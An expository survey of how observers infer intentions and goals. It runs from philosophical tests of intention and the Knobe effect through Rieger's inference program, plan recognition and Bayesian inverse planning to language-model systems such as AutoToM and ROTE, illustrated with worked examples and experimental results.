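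The definition would have trouble with the John who has both motives if any injury to Bill, however it came about, would make Mary fond of John. Guaranteeing the injury would then guarantee her affection too, giving John 20 without a punch. Because the injury would be enough by itself, the definition would no longer count Mary's affection as intended, even though John would have hit Bill for that alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem with a student who studies for good grades, which will also get her a job. She would study for either one alone, but the definition leaves out the job. They fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from the grades, which separates what she values about the grades from their usefulness in getting the job.

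We can't tell from any of this which John we are dealing with. To apply the test, we would need to know either what he values or what he would have done in other circumstances.

### Testing an agent by changing its circumstances

So far the test identifies which results an agent was trying to affect, but not in which direction. A surgeon who removes a tumour is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that the agent intends the best outcome he considers possible.

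Ward and colleagues object to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention because the best outcome may be one that the agent can't influence. In their example, a program recommends videos and scores a point when the user watches. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program an especially high score, but nothing it recommends can send him to sleep. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends him to "watch" only in the cases where he falls asleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this by specifying the circumstances as well as the result. They guarantee the result only in a minimal set of circumstances, which excludes those where it would have happened whatever the agent did. They prove that an agent who intentionally causes something in this sense must also have caused it according to the agent's own understanding of the situation.

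That last qualification adds Rieger's knowledge check to the test. Both papers discuss a man, also called Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not know who the pedestrian was, so the collision was not an attempt to kill his uncle.

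Ward and colleagues also propose a version that doesn't require the observer to know the agent's values. The observer guarantees a result and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this gives the same answer as the version based on values if the agent chooses optimally however the observer alters its circumstances, and switches from its original policy whenever the alternative is at least as good. They apply the method to CoinRun, a video game in which the player is supposed to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, the agent still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there.

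In practice it is hard to guarantee one result without changing anything else. Suppose someone tests why Andy blows on his meat by cooling it with a fan. If he stops blowing, he may have wanted the meat cool, or he may have been blowing to see the steam swirl, since cool meat doesn't steam. Ward and colleagues ran into a similar problem with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. It translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make it. The refusal could mean that GPT-4 had been translating to teach the user, but the added sentence also named the explosive in English, which may have changed how the model interpreted the request or how much weight it gave to avoiding harm.

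### Side effects that people call intentional

People's moral judgements often depend on what they think someone intended. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of a person who raises her hand and hits somebody who is getting up from a chair. We blame her more if she meant to hit him than if she was volunteering to answer a question. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) found that moral judgements can also affect what people think someone intended.

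Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment" (quoted in Machery, 2008, *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*), adds that he only wants to make as much profit as possible, and starts the program. The second story is the same except that the program will help the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either. Each participant then said whether the chairman had intentionally harmed (or, in the second story, helped) the environment.

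About 82 per cent of those who read the first story said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read the second said that he did not help it intentionally. *The Knobe Effect*, a later discussion of the finding, lists replications with other stories, in other cultures and with participants of different ages. Yet the chairman has the same purpose in both stories. He would have started the program even if it had no effect on the environment, so by the counterfactual test he intended neither the harm nor the help.

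One explanation is that morality is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. If so, the participants were using the word correctly, and the counterfactual test identifies only the purpose for which a person acts. Knobe makes a similar distinction in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, where he defines a side effect as something the agent knows he will bring about but doesn't act in order to bring about. This definition leaves open whether he brought it about intentionally. On this view, the chairman can have harmed the environment intentionally even though he did not start the program in order to harm it.

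Other explanations do not make moral judgment part of the concept of intentional action. Participants may have let a wish to blame the chairman affect their answer, or they may have worried that saying "not intentionally" would sound like excusing him. Machery suggests that people are responding to cost rather than morality. They see the harm as a cost that the chairman knowingly incurred for profit, and they think of such costs as incurred intentionally. The help was not a cost, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it. This would also explain the case of Mary in the burning house, whose burns are a cost but not a moral wrong.

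Knobe cautioned that ordinary language does not settle which side effects are really intentional. For inferring desires, the wording of the question matters more than which explanation is right. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked about Hank's purpose: whether he threw the switch "in order to" kill. Asking what an agent did intentionally may also bring up harms he merely accepted, so it would be a mistake to treat every answer as something he wanted.

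## From an immediate want to the plan behind it

Suppose an observer has correctly worked out that Andy wants to cool the meat. That only partly explains why he is blowing on it, because hardly anyone wants cool meat for its own sake. He may be about to eat it, feed it to his daughter, or slice it for tomorrow's sandwiches. In each case he would do something different next and have a different reason to stop. If he is cooling the meat for his daughter and she falls asleep, he may leave it on the plate.

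Rieger's POSTSCAN procedure could not infer that Andy wanted the meat cool so he could eat it. It traced the chain of results that an action causes, but cool meat doesn't cause Andy to eat. To connect the cool meat to the meal, the program needed information about what a state makes possible.

### What a wanted state makes possible

Rieger called this kind of reasoning enablement prediction. Some states are familiar conditions for a particular action. For instance, food has to be cool enough before anyone can eat it. If someone wants such a state, he may want to perform the action.

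In the meat example, the program starts from POSTSCAN's conjecture that Andy wants the temperature of the meat to be low. It runs the inference molecule for TEMPERATURE and keeps only the conclusions about actions that a low temperature would allow. The molecule finds that the cool object would be meat, which is food, and produces a single action, Andy eating it. The program then adds that Andy wants to eat the meat and that this want probably caused him to want it cool. If he had been blowing on molten glass, the molecule would have produced different actions.

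The chain can be longer, as in another of Rieger's examples, "John asked Mary where Fred was", followed by "John wanted to give Fred some keys." If Mary answers, John will know where Fred is, so he may have asked because he wanted to know. Knowing would let him go there, so he may want to do that too. Being with Fred would make many things possible, so the program can make only a vague prediction, such as that John wants to talk to him or do something that requires being near him. Handing over keys fits that prediction, and Rieger hoped the program would connect the two sentences here.

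When someone wants an object, its usual purpose suggests what they will do with it. Rieger treated this as a special case and called it function inference. In an example from *Understanding Conceptual Inference*, John wants a knife, so he probably wants to cut something. Similarly, a place suggests what someone wants to do there. Given "Rita went to the store", MEMORY inferred that she wanted to be at the store, looked up what people normally do in stores, and concluded that she wanted to exchange money for some unknown object.

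People sometimes use things for other purposes, so the program checks for exceptions before applying the rule. It looks for an unusual connection between the person and the object. Rieger imagines a man who pours chocolate sundaes down women's dresses. If this man asks for a sundae, the program should find the stored fact about his habit and not infer that he wants to eat the sundae. The program also considers what the person is already likely to be doing. In "A fly was aggravating Bill. Bill asked Pete to hand him the newspaper", Bill will probably want to hit the fly with something, and a newspaper is suitable, so the program infers that he wants to swat the fly, not read the news. Unlike POSTSCAN, function inference uses information about the particular person and his situation.

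### Predicting actions from wants

Action prediction runs the other way from motivational inference. It starts with something a person wants and works out what he is likely to do about it. Rieger traces the reasoning for "John wanted some nails":

1. People usually come to possess something because somebody transfers it to them, so John may want someone to transfer nails to him.
2. Nails are hardware, and hardware stores supply hardware, so the someone may be a hardware store.
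3. Stores hand over goods in return for money, so John may want to pay a store.
4. To pay, he needs money and has to be at the store. The program assumes that he has money, because people normally do, but it can't assume that he is already there.
5. He therefore probably wants to be at the store, and may go there.

If the next sentence is "He went to the hardware store", the program has already predicted the trip and recorded a reason for it.

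An observer can sometimes predict what a person will want before the person acts. For example, the program reads, "Baby Billy was running into the street. Mary ran after him." From the first sentence, it can infer that a car may hit Billy. Unless Mary strongly dislikes him, she will probably want to prevent this by removing one of the conditions that allow him to run, such as a clear path or contact between his feet and the ground. She can block his way or pick him up, but she must be near him to do either. The program can therefore explain why she runs after him as soon as it reads the second sentence.

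An observer can also use predictions like these to check a guess about what someone wants. If Andy wants to eat the meat, he will probably bite into it soon. If he puts it in the fridge, either the guess was wrong or he has changed his mind. A successful prediction is strong evidence only if few other wants would have led to the same action. John's trip to the hardware store is good evidence that he wanted something sold there, but weak evidence that he wanted nails.

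Like the program's other inferences, these predictions depend on the assumption that John has the knowledge stored in the program. Rieger thought this assumption was reasonable for such simple episodes, but the predictions may be irrelevant if John has quite different ideas about how to get nails.

### How quickly the guesses multiply

Each of these inferences is plausible on its own, but a program that makes all of them soon has too many. Suppose that every action has five probable results, and that each result would enable five further actions for which the actor might have wanted it. These figures are invented, but they are modest for something like blowing on meat. If the program treats each further action in the same way, the numbers grow as follows:

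| Step | Results he may have wanted | Actions he may have wanted them for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 125 | 625 |
| 3 | 3,125 | 15,625 |

After three steps, the program has 19,530 conjectures about why Andy blew on his meat. Its cut-off for doubtful conclusions might not remove any of them, because none took more than six inferences to reach. MEMORY avoided this problem only because it had so few rules.

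Rieger defended this waste as necessary for finding the few inferences that connect one sentence with another, although he didn't want the program to spend much effort on states that could enable many actions. His defence works only if the connections the program finds are meaningful. A match is unlikely to be a coincidence when the program makes a few dozen conjectures about each sentence, but if it makes 19,530, some will probably match by accident, and the program needs another way to tell which matches reveal the character's purpose.

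Norvig (1986), in *Unified Theory of Inference for Text Understanding*, criticises the design instead for requiring programmers to write the same knowledge more than once. For example, buying something makes the buyer its owner. Rieger's system needs one rule from purchase to ownership, to infer what a buyer wanted, and another from ownership back to purchase, to predict what someone who wants to own a thing will do.

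Norvig's own program, FAUSTUS, stores facts in a network of concepts that it can search in any direction. It follows links outwards from each concept in the text for a limited distance, and evaluates an inference only where two paths meet and form one of a few fixed patterns. In one of its stories, a boy named Chang sets off with his net, hoping to catch fish that his family can sell to buy bread. The paths from the net and the catching meet at "trapping device", so FAUSTUS infers that Chang will catch the fish with the net. Norvig did not want a program to infer that Chang has a grandmother, which is certainly true but doesn't connect anything in the story.

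### Scripts, plans and goals

Schank's group also moved away from open-ended chaining. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) recalls that the group had come to see filling in causal chains as the main task of inference. His stated reason for the change is that this approach could not connect some texts at all, rather than that it produced too many inferences. If a story says only that someone entered a restaurant, a program can't infer how entering is connected with ordering or paying. Storytellers leave out the steps because they assume everyone knows them. Schank concluded that inferring such a chain "bit by bit is impossible".

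The group's solution was the script, a ready-made sequence of events for a familiar situation. A program that recognises the restaurant script can get the diner's purpose from it, along with the rest of the routine.

Cullingford's program SAM used scripts to understand stories. Norvig reports that this worked only when a story closely followed a known script. DeJong's later program FRUMP used sketchier scripts on stories taken directly from a news wire. It correctly summarised over half of those that referred to a script it had, though it extracted less information from each.

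Neither program could infer much about someone who was improvising. Schank and his colleagues decided that scripts grew out of plans, which grew out of goals. To understand an action, a program would need to infer which plan it belonged to, why the person had chosen that plan, and what goal the plan served. It could then use the goal to infer what other plans the person might try if this one failed.

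Wilensky's program PAM applied these ideas to stories. As Norvig describes it, PAM classified each sentence as reporting either a goal or an action. For each action, it searched for a plan that could include the action and serve a known goal. Suppose a program of this type reads that Andy was hungry and that he blew on his meat. It would look for a plan that includes cooling food, find the plan of eating it, and connect that plan to his hunger. It would make no inference about steam drifting from the meat, because steam plays no part in any plan for satisfying hunger. Norvig notes that PAM found many connections between plans and goals but had difficulty finding other kinds.

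### Explaining several actions with as few plans as possible

Often more than one plan would explain an action, so an observer needs a way to choose. The psychologist Herbert Clark proposed that listeners connect sentences with the shortest chain of inferences that fits what the speaker is trying to convey. Norvig tests this rule on a short story: "John got a book. He sat on a couch. He flicked the light switch." John may have turned the light on, which brightened the room, lit the book, let him see the writing and let him understand it. Or he may have turned the light off, which made the room dark and let him sleep. The sleep explanation has two links and the reading explanation has four, yet reading seems more likely.

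Kautz and Allen (1986), in *Generalized Plan Recognition*, count plans instead of links. Their observer has a library that lists the steps of each plan and shows which plans are special cases of others, as reading a novel is a special case of reading. The observer then makes three assumptions:

- The library is complete, so it contains every plan in which an observed action could be a step.
- Every observed action belongs to some plan that the agent is carrying out for its own sake.
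- The agent is carrying out as few of these plans as the observations allow.

Kautz and Allen express the assumptions in formal logic, so the observer can deduce what the agent is doing. An invented library for John might look like this:

| Observed action | Plans that include it |
|---|---|
| Gets a book | Reading, pressing flowers |
| Sits on the couch | Reading, sleeping |
| Flicks the light switch | Reading, sleeping, going out |

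Reading explains all three actions, whereas sleeping explains only two and would require a second plan, such as pressing flowers, to account for the book. The method therefore selects reading, however many causal links the explanation contains. If the observer had seen only the couch and the light switch, either reading or sleeping would have explained both, and he could conclude only that John was doing one or the other.

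The method cannot account for how common each plan is. Suppose the library also includes signalling to a spy across the street, using a code from the book. This plan covers all three actions as well as reading does, so the observer could not rule it out. Counting plans also goes wrong when people have several plans at once. John may have fetched the book for the morning and then gone to sleep. If his real purpose is missing from the library, the observer may confidently deduce the wrong one.

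### Comparing the costs of plans

In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) do without a plan library. Their observer needs to know the starting situation, the effects and cost of each action, and the possible goals with their prior probabilities. An ordinary planning program can then construct plans as needed.

For each goal G, the planner solves two problems. It finds the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions O in the right order, perhaps with other actions in between. It also finds the cheapest plan for G that does not include them in this way. The probability of the observations is then

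P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × [cost without O − cost with O])).

This is a noisy-rational choice between following the observed actions and not following them, where each option's value is the negative of the effort it takes. The probability of following the observed actions is above one half if avoiding them would make G take more effort to reach, and below one half if they are a detour. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal.

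For example, suppose Andy gets up from the table and crosses a kitchen floor made of square tiles. He can step north, south, east or west, and each step costs 1. The fridge is four tiles east of him, the sink is four tiles east and four north, and the back door is four tiles north. He takes two steps east. With β = 1 and equal priors, the results are as follows:

| Goal | Cost with the two steps | Cost without them | P(O given goal) | Posterior |
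|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 4 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Sink | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Back door | 8 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

To reach the fridge without taking those two steps, Andy would have to leave the row of tiles and come back to it, which makes the route 2 steps longer. The sink has many shortest routes, so he could start differently without walking any farther. The sink and the door show why the method compares the lengths of two routes to each goal. If Andy starts with two steps east, he needs 8 steps in all to reach either one, but 8 steps is the shortest possible distance to the sink and twice the shortest distance to the door.

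If Andy's third step is north, the probability that his goal is the sink rises to 0.78 and the probability that it is the fridge falls to 0.19, because reaching the fridge this way would take 6 steps instead of 4. The observer can revise these estimates after every step. With three possible goals, each revision requires solving six planning problems, regardless of how many side effects Andy's steps have. But these problems can be hard when there are many possible actions.

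The formula is an approximation because it uses only the shortest plan of each type. Of the 70 shortest routes to the sink, 15 begin with two steps east. If Andy wanted to reach the sink and picked one of these routes at random, he would begin this way with probability 0.21. The formula gives 0.50, which makes the sink seem a more likely goal than it should.

Ramírez and Geffner also assume that actions have fixed effects and that the agent and the observer both know the starting situation. The second assumption leads to the same problem as the spoiled hamburger. Suppose Andy wants biscuits and thinks they are in the cupboard by the sink, while the observer knows they are by the back door. His walk towards the sink will count as a detour in the planner's calculations, so the observer will conclude that he wants something else.

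Describing every action accurately is laborious, and some recent methods learn from examples of behaviour instead. In *GRAML* (2025), Shamir and Mirsky train a neural network to represent sequences of behaviour so that those with the same goal are close together and those with different goals are far apart. The observer can add a new goal with as little as one example of behaviour that leads to it. But every goal needs an example, and when an agent pursues a goal that has none, the closest match will be wrong.

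## Weighing possible goals by how well they predict the action

Ramírez and Geffner's method evaluates each possible goal by comparing the lengths of two routes. Bayesian inverse planning uses a fuller model of how the agent chooses. For each goal, a noisy-rational choice model gives the probability of the observed action, and Bayes' rule combines it with the goal's prior.

Suppose Andy can blow on his hot meat, wait, or eat it now, and the observer considers three goals: eating the meat soon, eating it later, and making the steam move. The observer has to say how much each action would be worth to Andy under each goal. If Andy wants to eat soon, blowing is worth the most, but waiting is worth something too, because meat also cools by itself. If he wants to eat later, blowing is a waste of breath. With invented values and β = 1, the calculation looks like this:

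| Goal | Value of blowing | Value of waiting | Value of eating now | Prior | Chance that he blows | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat soon | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.399 | 0.84 |
| Eat later | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.037 | 0.08 |
| Make the steam move | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.039 | 0.08 |

For eating soon, the chance that he blows is exp(2) ÷ [exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)], or 7.39 ÷ 11.11. As in the earlier example, the steam goal predicts the breath best, but its low prior keeps it from being the most probable goal. Eating later has a much higher prior than steam but predicts the breath badly, so the two end up almost equally probable.

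The observer can use the same table to interpret other actions. If Andy had waited, eating later would have become the most probable goal, at 64 per cent, and the probability of steam would have dropped to 1 per cent.

If Andy chose more carefully, with β = 4, a single breath would nearly rule out the goal of eating later, since someone with that goal would almost never blow. But the probability that he likes steam would stay at 8 per cent, because blowing is the best action for both remaining goals, and the odds between them would stay close to the prior 12 to 1. With β = 1, repeated breaths help a little to separate these two goals, because each further breath is slightly more probable if Andy likes steam. If the meat somehow stayed hot, steam would become more probable than eating soon on the fifteenth breath.

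### Goals in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a small maze with three lettered goals and a wall in the way. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. Each animation paused partway so that participants could rate how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in the position of one goal, the path of the dot, and whether the wall had a gap in it.

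Goals A and B lay beyond the wall, A in the upper corner and B in the lower. When the wall was solid, the shortest route to both goals went round it, and participants rated the two about equally likely as the dot took that route. When the wall had a gap, a dot heading for B could have gone straight through, so participants who saw it go round thought B much less likely, even though its moves were exactly the same.

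The researchers compared these ratings with four models. In the first, the agent has a single fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change along the way. In the third, the agent can visit one other place before its final goal, as someone might stop at a shop on the way home. The fourth is a simple rule of thumb that uses only the latest move and infers that the agent wants whatever it moved towards.

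In a second experiment, 16 people saw more of each path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien travel to the same destination one or more times and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The correlations between the models and the average judgements were as follows:

| What people judged | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Possible stop on the way | Latest move only |
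|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal now | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| The next route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model. Most of the paths led fairly directly to a goal, so the latest move was a good guide to it. The predictions of the two differed just after the dot had passed the wall, when its last few steps suited A and B equally. Participants remembered that the dot had avoided the gap and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the rule of thumb gave them about the same probability. If the dot then turned towards B, participants quickly changed their minds. The model with a fixed goal still gave A the higher probability, because under that model the turn could only be a mistake.

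The third experiment concerned detours. An observer can explain any path perfectly by supposing that the agent wanted to visit every square on it in turn, so a good fit is not enough to justify a complicated goal. Bayesian inference therefore gives complicated goals a lower prior. A short detour may then be a slip, but a long one would take many slips in a row, so an intended stop on the way becomes the better explanation. The case for a stop is stronger still if the agent passes through the same spot from several starting points. Participants' predictions followed both patterns. The model with a changing goal did badly here because it explained each detour as a change of goal and so predicted more changes later.

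The model that performed best in the third experiment was different from the one that performed best in the first two, and the researchers fitted the models' settings to each experiment separately. The best estimate of how often goals change, for example, was 0.25 per move in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. The results are therefore stronger evidence that people reason backwards from something like planning than that they use any particular set of goals. Inferring goals was also easier in the mazes than in the example of Andy's supper, because in the first two experiments the possible goals were shown on the screen, labelled with letters.

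### Beliefs and desires together

All the maze models assumed that the agent sees its surroundings as they are. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, sometimes come to the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

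People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and hoped to find that truck behind the building. Rieger's POSTSCAN procedure could not have produced this explanation, because it builds its list of wants from the results of the action. The student's walk let him see the Lebanese truck and took him to the Korean one, but it did not lead him to the Mexican truck, which was not there.

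To reach such conclusions, the model considers beliefs and desires in combination. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent acts on an estimate of the state. For a single action, the calculation is

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | later belief, desires) × P(later belief | percept, earlier belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(earlier belief, desires, situation).

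The rightmost factor is the prior. The factor to its left is the probability that the agent sees a particular thing from where he stands, which depends on his line of sight. The next factor to the left describes how he revises his belief after seeing it, and the leftmost describes noisy-rational choice given that revised belief.

A simpler version, with invented numbers, works for Rieger's example of the spoiled hamburger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that John knows the meat is bad and a 1% chance that he wants to be ill.

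| What John believes | What John wants | Prior | Chance that he eats it | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meat is fine | A meal | 0.792 | 0.70 | 0.993 |
| The meat is bad | A meal | 0.198 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| The meat is fine | To be ill | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| The meat is bad | To be ill | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.003 |

When the observer sees John eat the hamburger, the probability that he knew the meat was bad falls from 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent, because people who know meat is bad and want a meal hardly ever eat it. If the observer then learns that someone had warned John and that he believed the warning, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability that he wanted to be ill rises to 48 per cent. Rieger's program needed separate checks for knowledge and for peculiar wants, but here a single calculation weighs them against each other.

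Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a series of food-truck scenes and asked them to rate both the student's liking for each truck and his original belief about the far spot. They compared the ratings with their full model, two reduced versions of it, and a formula that works from the student's movements without any reference to his mind. The correlations across 73 scenes were as follows:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
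|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that assumes the student knows everything can't explain why he looked behind the building, and its estimates of what he wanted are less accurate as a result. The effort of walking also matters, because a trip round the building suggests a strong hope only if the student would have preferred not to make it.

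The formula based on movement predicted beliefs as well as the full model did, but this result overstates how good the formula is. The researchers had fitted its ten weights to participants' ratings, and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and varied little within each. They had to refit it, with 48 weights, for a second experiment, in which people saw a customer searching but could not see which food carts he had found. Participants knew that he preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the first two carts might be closed. If he looked at the north cart, then the west one, and then returned to the north, most people inferred that the north cart was Burmese and that the west one was Afghani but closed, since he would have stayed there if it had been open. The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91, against 0.61 for the formula.

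For desires, the full model predicted the differences between seven broad types of scene, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot first, but not the small differences within a type. The researchers also left five of their 78 scenes out of the analysis because no rational student would have behaved as the student in them did. The correlations therefore cover only how people interpret rational behaviour.

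### What effort reveals about value

In the table for Andy's supper, the observer assigned the values before watching. But watching someone act can also reveal how much he values a thing. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people do this by assuming that others weigh rewards against costs:

utility = reward − cost.

A person who could do nothing instead should act only when the reward outweighs the effort or sacrifice required. The effort or sacrifice he accepts therefore sets a lower limit on how much he wants the result, and what he refuses sets an upper limit. If Andy blows on his meat for a full minute, he probably wants it cool more than his brother does, who gives up after two breaths. If Andy has asthma, the same minute suggests a stronger wish, because each breath is harder for him. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the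 brother may not care about the meat or may be short of breath himself.

Infants seem to draw similar conclusions. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), infants watched a cartoon character jump over barriers to reach two targets. It reached both equally often, but it jumped a higher barrier for one than for the other. When the character later chose freely between them, the infants looked longer if it went to the target it had made less effort to reach. Psychologists usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise. The result held when the researchers replaced the barriers with slopes or with gaps of different widths, so the infants were probably responding to effort in general rather than to the sight of a tall barrier.

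Looking times suggest that the ranking comes early and doesn't depend on language, though they can't show that a ten-month-old subtracts a cost from a reward. They also fit the food-truck experiment, in which the model without walking costs predicted adults' judgements badly.

### Where the list of goals comes from

In every example so far, the observer has been given a list of possible goals. The experimenters chose the letters in the maze and the trucks on the campus, and the three goals for Andy were also invented. If the true goal is missing from the list, the calculation still divides all the probability among the listed goals, so the result doesn't reveal the omission.

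Suppose Andy bites straight into the scalding meat. With β = 1, the probability of eating now is 0.09 if he wants to eat soon and 0.11 under each of the other two goals. The posteriors are 0.56 for eating soon, 0.39 for eating later and 0.06 for steam, almost the same as the priors. The observer still clearly favours eating soon, although none of the three goals gives Andy a reason to burn his mouth. He may have a goal the observer didn't consider, such as winning a bet with his brother.

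Before scaling, the products add up to 0.48 when Andy blows but only 0.10 when he bites, so the bite was surprising on the observer's assumptions. A low total can mean that a goal is missing, but it can also mean that Andy made an uncommon mistake. Even if the observer guesses correctly that a goal is missing, he can't tell from the total which one it is.

Rieger's program generated its own list of possible goals but couldn't rank them well, whereas inverse planning ranks goals well but has to be given the list. Some recent systems combine the two strengths by using a large language model to generate the list. The model is trained on a huge amount of text about people and what they want, so it can generate a bet between brothers as readily as a wish for cool meat.

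### Language models as proposers

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, built a system that answers questions about the mental states of people in stories and videos. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states. For each question, the system goes through these steps:

1. A language model picks out what an observer could see or hear: the situation, the actions and any speech, in order.
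2. It proposes a small model of the character's mind that contains only the variables the question seems to need, such as a belief or a goal, and considers only the latest moment in the story.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, and the system discards those that fit the situation badly.
4. It estimates the separate probabilities that the calculation requires, such as how likely the character would be to act in this way given a certain goal and belief. The system combines them by Bayes' rule.
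5. If the answer is too uncertain, the system tries adding another variable, or an earlier moment, and calculates again.

The system decides whether to continue by giving each model of the character's mind a score:

U = −H − α × (number of hidden variables).

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one possibility is certain. The second term is a penalty for complexity, and α sets its size. In one of the stories, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. The system must infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first model includes what she may have seen and what she may believe but leaves out what she does. It gives each answer a probability of 0.50, so the entropy is 0.693. With a penalty of 0.04, the score is −0.733, just below the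 threshold of −0.693. The system therefore adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to knowingly use damaged roses, so her action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to make the proposals and estimates, and compared the results with GPT-4o answering directly. They also tested SimToM, which prompts the same language model to take the character's perspective, and a version of AutoToM with variables chosen by people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

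| Test | GPT-4o directly | SimToM | AutoToM | AutoToM, variables chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 79.9 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 77.5 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 47.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Average | 63.4 | 65.4 | 80.9 | 82.7 |

AutoToM improved most over GPT-4o on MMToM-QA, which combines video with text and has very long descriptions of what people do. It used the same language model and the same descriptions, so the gain must come from how it organises the inference. It also came close to the version with hand-chosen variables, which suggests that it usually finds the relevant ones by itself. SymbolicToM, a specialised system, did better on ToMi, scoring 98.6, but it works on no other test in the table. The comparison dates from early 2025, and newer language models may need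 less help organising the inference.

These tests are a better measure of choosing an answer than of coming up with one. The question about Kavya came with two beliefs to choose between, so the language model only had to fill in what she might have seen or been trying to do. An observer who asks why Andy is blowing on his meat has to think of the possible reasons without being given any.

Using the language model to estimate the probabilities also has a drawback. In the maze experiments, a planner calculated how an agent with each goal would behave, whereas in AutoToM the language model estimates this itself. If it is wrong about how people behave, the same error may affect both the goals it proposes and how it scores them. The score U doesn't detect such errors, because it favors models of the character's mind that produce confident answers, whether or not those answers are right.

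Zhang and colleagues report three kinds of failure: the language model sometimes generates irrelevant possibilities, it estimates probabilities inaccurately when several possibilities are similar, and the system sometimes omits a relevant variable. The second failure would make it harder to infer Andy's goal. "He wants to eat the meat", "he wants to taste the meat" and "he wants his supper" may be one goal or three, and if they are one, an observer who lists them separately has split that goal's probability among them.

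### Inferring a program instead of a goal

Much behaviour is routine. A pedestrian who waits for the green light follows a familiar script, so others can predict what she will do without knowing where she is going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore infers the routine itself, as a short program. Its system, ROTE, prompts a language model to write several Python programs that might have produced the observed behaviour, then weights them using Bayesian inference.

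Each program predicts one action at every step. To allow for slips, ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. Suppose ε is 0.1 and Andy can blow, wait or bite. One program is "blow while the meat steams, then bite", and another is "always blow". Andy blows twice and, when the steam has gone, bites. The first program predicts all three actions, so it gives them a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The second mispredicts the last action, so it gives them a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.041. If the two programs were equally probable beforehand, the first now has a probability of 95 per cent.

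Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks, where ten hand-written programs controlled the agents. Some agents patrolled the walls, while others fetched blocks of a certain colour. ROTE had to predict their next moves without seeing the programs. It did better than three alternatives: AutoToM, a language model that predicted the next action directly, and a neural network trained to imitate the agents. The researchers then asked ten people to act out the same ten routines, and had 25 others watch part of a recording and predict the next five moves. ROTE again outperformed the alternatives, and it predicted the people's moves about as accurately as the human predictors did.

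The results behind that average varied by task. ROTE beat people at predicting repetitive movements, such as going up until blocked and then down, but people were much better at anticipating someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner, presumably because they understood the goal and so knew what remained to be done. The participants whose moves ROTE predicted were also following instructions to carry out a routine, the behaviour that best suits a method that looks for routines.

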